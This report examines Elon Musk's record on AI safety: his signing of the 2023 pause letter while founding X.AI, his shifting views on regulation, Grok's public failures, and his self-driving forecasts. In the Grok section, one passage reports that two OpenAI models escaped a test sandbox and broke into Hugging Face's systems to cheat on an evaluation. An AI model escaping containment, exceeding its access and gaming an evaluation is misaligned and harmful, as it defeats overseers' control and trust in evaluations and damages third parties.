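Musk's companies have separate cases against OpenAI, and an appeal in one of them can easily be mistaken for his own. xAI accused OpenAI of poaching its engineers to obtain trade secrets. Another judge, Rita Lin, dismissed that case for the second time on 15 June 2026, finding that the complaint rested on speculation, and xAI gave notice of an appeal in July (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI wants its legal fees from xAI, while Apple comes for OpenAI*). It filed its opening brief at the Ninth Circuit in August. In Texas, X and SpaceXAI (xAI's name after its merger with SpaceX) sued Apple and OpenAI under competition law. They resolved their claims against Apple in September, but Katz (2026) reported in *Elon Musk's X, SpaceXAI Resolve Apple Antitrust Claims* that the case against OpenAI was continuing.

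## The pause, regulation and the company he was starting

Musk told Faber he "knew it would be futile" when he signed the pause letter, according to CNBC's transcript. He signed because Max Tegmark, who heads the Future of Life Institute, wanted him to, and because he could then say that "for the record" he had recommended a pause. Faber pointed out that Musk was starting an AI company himself and asked how it would differ from OpenAI or Google's parent, Alphabet, but Musk would not say.

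### What the letter asked for

The letter, the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), asked all laboratories to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The pause had to be public and verifiable and include "all key actors", and governments were to impose a moratorium if the laboratories could not arrange it quickly. Laboratories and outside experts would use the pause to write shared safety rules, which independent experts would audit. Any system that followed the rules should be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". The letter did not ask for a halt to AI research in general. It also called for new regulators, tracking of the most capable systems and of large pools of computing power, and liability for harm caused by AI.

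Fortune (2023) noted that the letter did not explain how anyone would verify a pause. This gives Musk's pessimism some support, because a laboratory that cannot check whether its rivals have stopped has good reason to continue.

### The letter and the filing

Musk had already set up a competitor when the letter he signed came out. A Nevada filing for X.AI, dated 9 March 2023, names him as sole director, according to Fox Business' *Elon Musk launches new artificial intelligence company, X.AI*. The letter is dated 22 March, 13 days later. It was in the news by 29 March, with more than 1,100 signatories, at least two weeks before the company's papers surfaced on 14 April, as IndustryWeek's *Elon Musk Forms X.AI Artificial Intelligence Company* (2023) reported.

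This led to the charge that he wanted his rivals to pause while he caught up. Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, said he was wary of anyone who signed a call for a pause while trying to speed up their own work. *Elon Musk unveils A.I. startup with execs from DeepMind and Microsoft* (Metz and McBride, 2023) quoted him and cited an April Financial Times report that Musk had bought thousands of Nvidia processors for the project. Hoffman was not a neutral judge, since he had sat on OpenAI's board and co-founded another AI company, Inflection.

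The terms of the letter make the charge more plausible than Hoffman's remark does. They covered only systems more powerful than GPT-4, and X.AI had no system yet. X.AI could have spent the six months hiring people, buying chips and training a first model without breaking the pause, while OpenAI would have had to delay its next model.

Musk could consistently want a rule that binds everybody and still compete until the rule exists, just as a business owner can support a higher minimum wage without being the first to pay it. Stopping alone would have put him further behind Google and OpenAI without making either of them more careful. If he was telling Faber the truth about expecting no pause, he can't have been counting on one to help him catch up. But in that case he also gave up nothing by signing, so his signature is weak evidence that he would have accepted a pause that hurt his own company.

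His silence about X.AI is harder to defend. At the trial, Savitt asked him why he had not disclosed the company when he signed the letter. Musk answered that it was "just an open, non-binding letter" with hundreds of other signatories, according to the trial log *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle*. But a non-binding letter gets its force from the people who sign it, so their interests matter. According to the log, Musk signed shortly before he incorporated the company. The incorporation filing, however, came before the letter was published.

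### Musk's position on regulation

Musk did not call for regulation in the CNBC interview. He came closest when he said people should take whatever actions they could think of to make a disaster less likely, but he didn't mention governments. The letter he had signed asked for regulators, though he described it to Faber only as a recommendation to pause.

He had called for regulation a month earlier, in an interview with Tucker Carlson on Fox News, and people may have confused the two interviews. National Review quoted him as telling Carlson that "there should be government oversight" of AI, as there is of food, drugs and air traffic. He warned that if the rules came only after something terrible happened, AI might already be in control. In a passage quoted by PYMNTS, he said he had long been "a strong advocate of AI regulation" and had plenty of experience of being regulated through his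 car and rocket companies. KTVZ, an Oregon television station, quoted him as saying, "It's not fun to be regulated."

He repeated the call in September 2023, after the closed Senate forum. "It's important for us to have a referee," he told reporters (CGTN, 2023). He also told the senators that he had raised the risks of superintelligence with senior officials in China, according to Edgerton. Fox Business' *Musk says AI industry needs a 'referee'* gives the steps he had in mind. A group would first study the technology, then propose rules, hear the industry's objections and reach something like a consensus before the rules became law. This is a sensible way to regulate most industries, but it would probably take years, and Musk had signed a letter asking for an immediate halt because the danger was too urgent for such a delay.

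In August 2024 Musk backed SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers of the largest models to test for catastrophic risks and guard against them. Hetzner (2024), in *Elon Musk backs California's AI safety bill, citing risk to the public*, wrote that his support came at a critical juncture. OpenAI opposed the bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it the following month. Musk's backing of the bill is the best evidence that he didn't support regulation only to slow his rivals, because it would have applied to his own company too.

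xAI has since fought a different California law, which requires AI companies to disclose what goes into training their models. A district court refused to block the law while the case continued. In July 2026 the state asked the Ninth Circuit to uphold that refusal, arguing that the law served an important public interest in transparency, according to Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*. Musk could consistently support one law and oppose the other, since a list of training data would do little to prevent a catastrophe.

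His views on government reviewers changed more clearly. In July 2026 he told The Economist that the leading companies should hold a call every few weeks to discuss safety, and give one another a week or two with new models before release. The government would step in only if a company had flagged a problem and the developer was not dealing with it. His reason was that officials without "a deep technical understanding" would struggle to judge whether a model was fit for release (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Musk says frontier AI models should face peer review from rival labs*). In 2023 he had wanted a regulator to act as a referee, and to begin by acquiring that understanding.

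Rivals have the expertise to find faults in each other's models and a motive to do so. But they also have a motive to exaggerate those faults, or to be lenient so that their own models get the same treatment. Musk's plan depends on companies trusting competitors with unreleased models, which even members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety group, do not do. Musk could have started by joining the forum, which Quiroz-Gutierrez notes xAI had not done.

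He was open to some government role. That same month he was among those who praised a proposal by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, for a standards body that the industry would fund and the federal government would oversee. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reported that reviews before release would be voluntary at first and could later become compulsory.

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay arguing that companies "must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development* (Murphy, 2026) reports that he was worried about AI systems that improve themselves faster than companies can control them. Amodei also promised to give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, and asked other companies to do the same. "Dario is right," Musk wrote on X. Gulf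 News' *Anthropic boss calls for AI slowdown, Altman and Musk agree* reports that Altman committed OpenAI to similar outside oversight, but mentions no such commitment from Musk. Three days later Musk mocked Anthropic and OpenAI on stage for warning about extinction while raising money.

Later that month he had a chance to accept outside scrutiny. New York City Council had asked the main AI companies to testify about safety, and Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta agreed to appear under oath, according to Stan (2026), in *'These firms owe it to the public'*. The council subpoenaed Musk and SpaceX's AI unit, but no one from SpaceX came to the hearing on 5 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *SpaceX Agrees to Testify to NYC Council on AI Safety After Subpoena* (2026), the company agreed to testify on 16 October only after the council said it would ask a judge to enforce the subpoena. SpaceX may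 have thought the hearing pointless because a city council has little power over frontier AI, but its four competitors attended.

### What X.AI became

Musk had told Carlson more about the company than he told Faber, saying he would launch a rival to ChatGPT called "TruthGPT", according to Fortune's *Elon Musk says he will launch a ChatGPT rival called 'TruthGPT'* (2023). On 12 July 2023, eight weeks after the CNBC interview, he launched the company as xAI, whose mission was to "understand the true nature of the universe". Metz and McBride counted 12 men on the team, including Musk, most of whom had worked at Google or DeepMind. Dan Hendrycks, director of the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, was an adviser.

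Musk also saw the mission as a way to make AI safe. He had told Carlson that an AI that cared about understanding the universe was "unlikely to annihilate humans because we are an interesting part of the universe", and that "hopefully" it would think so. But being interesting is not much protection. Scientists find mice interesting, but this does not benefit the mice in their laboratories. An AI could want to study people without caring whether they were free or happy, or how many of them there were.

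xAI was also a business, although Musk had told Faber that the profit motive could be dangerous. He went further at the trial. Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* reports him arguing that the only way to stop AI "killing us all" was to keep it from anyone trying to make money from it. Savitt asked whether running an AI company for profit was a safety risk, and Musk said it "creates some safety risk". Asked whether xAI suffered from that risk, he said "Yes", according to Bloomberg.

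Savitt also asked Musk why he had not started another nonprofit in the eight years since he left OpenAI. Musk replied that he thought OpenAI was the nonprofit he had started, "but they stole it" (Ortutay, 2026, *Elon Musk gets testy on the stand*). His answer explains his grievance but not why he chose a for-profit company. *The humiliating cross-examination of Elon Musk* (Legum, 2026) quotes a 2016 email that may explain the choice. In it, Musk told a colleague at Neuralink that making OpenAI a nonprofit might have been a mistake, because "sense of urgency is not as high". If he still believed that, he chose a for-profit company because it would move faster, even though he considered it riskier.

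Judge Gonzalez Rogers was telling both sides to stop discussing AI's threat to humanity when she remarked that Musk was building a company "in the exact same space". She added that people "don't want to put the future of humanity into Mr. Musk's hands". She was managing a trial about a charity, not ruling on xAI's safety, but Musk's lawyers had invited the comparison by presenting him as trying to protect the world from AI.

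SpaceX acquired xAI in early 2026 and sold shares to the public in June. The combined AI business took the name SpaceXAI in July, according to the Washington Examiner's *Elon Musk admits rival Anthropic is AI front-runner* (2026).

### Grok's safety record

xAI's chatbot, Grok, answers questions on X, so many of its failures have been public. In July 2025, the day before xAI launched Grok 4, it praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler" in posts on the site. xAI apologized and blamed a change to its software. Around the end of that year, users got Grok to edit photographs of real women and children into sexualized images, and xAI restricted the feature in January 2026 after regulators in several countries objected. Axios noted during Musk's testimony that neither Grok's racist posts nor its explicit images of children had yet come up at the trial. Savitt had only suggested that Grok was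 trained on racist and sexist content, and Musk answered that reading such material does not turn the reader into a racist or a sexist. That may be true of people, but Grok had already produced the posts.

Jimmy Ba, the co-founder who led research and safety, left in February 2026. By then half of the 12 founders had gone, Fortune (2026) reported. In June a former engineer sued, alleging that xAI fired him after he repeatedly warned about Grok's safety and bias, according to Law360's *Former XAI Engineer Says He Was Fired Over Safety Warnings*. In a letter about what SpaceX should tell investors, Guidelight AI Standards, a watchdog founded by two former OpenAI employees, said xAI's record was "serious enough to warrant scrutiny" but did not rule out "a better future for the company". Encode, an AI policy group, republished the passage.

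xAI is not the only company with serious failures. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from an isolated test environment and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, in order to cheat on an evaluation, as Quiroz-Gutierrez reported. The two records are hard to compare, since Grok's failures lay in what it wrote and drew for the public, while OpenAI's models carried out a cyberattack that nobody had asked for.

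### Three million driverless cars

Musk declined to describe X.AI and talked about Tesla instead. He said Tesla would have its "ChatGPT moment" when "suddenly 3 million cars will be able to drive themselves", with nobody at the wheel, "no later than next year", meaning by the end of 2024. Earlier in the interview he had said that full autonomy looked likely in 2023. Faber reminded him that he had made such promises before, and Musk admitted to "somewhat of a pathological optimism".

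As evidence, Musk said he had driven around Austin for several days, and around San Francisco, without having to take over. That was real progress, but several days of driving come to a few hundred miles, while American drivers average hundreds of thousands of miles between crashes reported to the police. A system could easily go several days without needing a driver to take over and still be far too dangerous for three million cars.

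The forecast failed. At the end of 2024 Tesla's customers still had to supervise their cars, and in January 2025 Musk told investors that many older Teslas would need a new computer to drive themselves, so a software update would not have been enough. Tesla began a small taxi service in Austin that June, with an employee in each car. Private owners were still supervising in August 2026. According to a Fortune headline displayed beside Ma's *Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust* (2026), Tesla's fine print required the 93-year-old in its advertisement to watch the road. When Musk spoke to Faber, Waymo, a sister company of Google, was already carrying passengers in Phoenix without a driver. Musk had dismissed its technology as working only in small, carefully mapped areas.

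### Swapping places with OpenAI

Musk also predicted that "Tesla would win" if it had to build a language model as good as ChatGPT and Microsoft and OpenAI had to build a self-driving car. The prediction has not been tested, because OpenAI has not tried to build a self-driving system for cars and Musk built his language models at xAI rather than Tesla. He testified in 2026 that Tesla was "not pursuing AGI" and was just trying to make a car drive from A to B. Savitt then produced a post from that March in which Musk said Tesla would be one of the companies to make AGI, as Legum reported.

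xAI's results offer a rough test of half the claim. In July 2026 Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models, called Grok 4.5 the "top non-Anthropic model", which is impressive for a company three years old. It suggests that Musk could assemble a team able to match OpenAI, at least briefly. It says less about Tesla, because he recruited many of xAI's founders from Google and DeepMind. Even then, three Anthropic models ranked above Grok, according to the Washington Examiner.

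By then Musk had stopped claiming to be ahead. He testified that xAI would probably not reach AGI first, according to The Verge's *Musk says xAI probably won't be the first to get to AGI*. In September 2025 he had said that winning "was never in the set of possible outcomes for Anthropic". In July 2026 he wrote, "I was clearly wrong about Anthropic," and called it "obviously currently the leader in AI".

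He was replying to someone who had said he could "kill" Anthropic. Anthropic was paying SpaceX $1.25 billion a month to use the data centres that xAI had built to train Grok, according to The Standard, a Kenyan newspaper. Musk was now in much the same position as Microsoft in 2023, when he warned Faber that the company could cut OpenAI off at any point. He wrote that he would never cut Anthropic off in a way that hurt it badly, but he had also said of the computing capacity, "We might need it back at some point."
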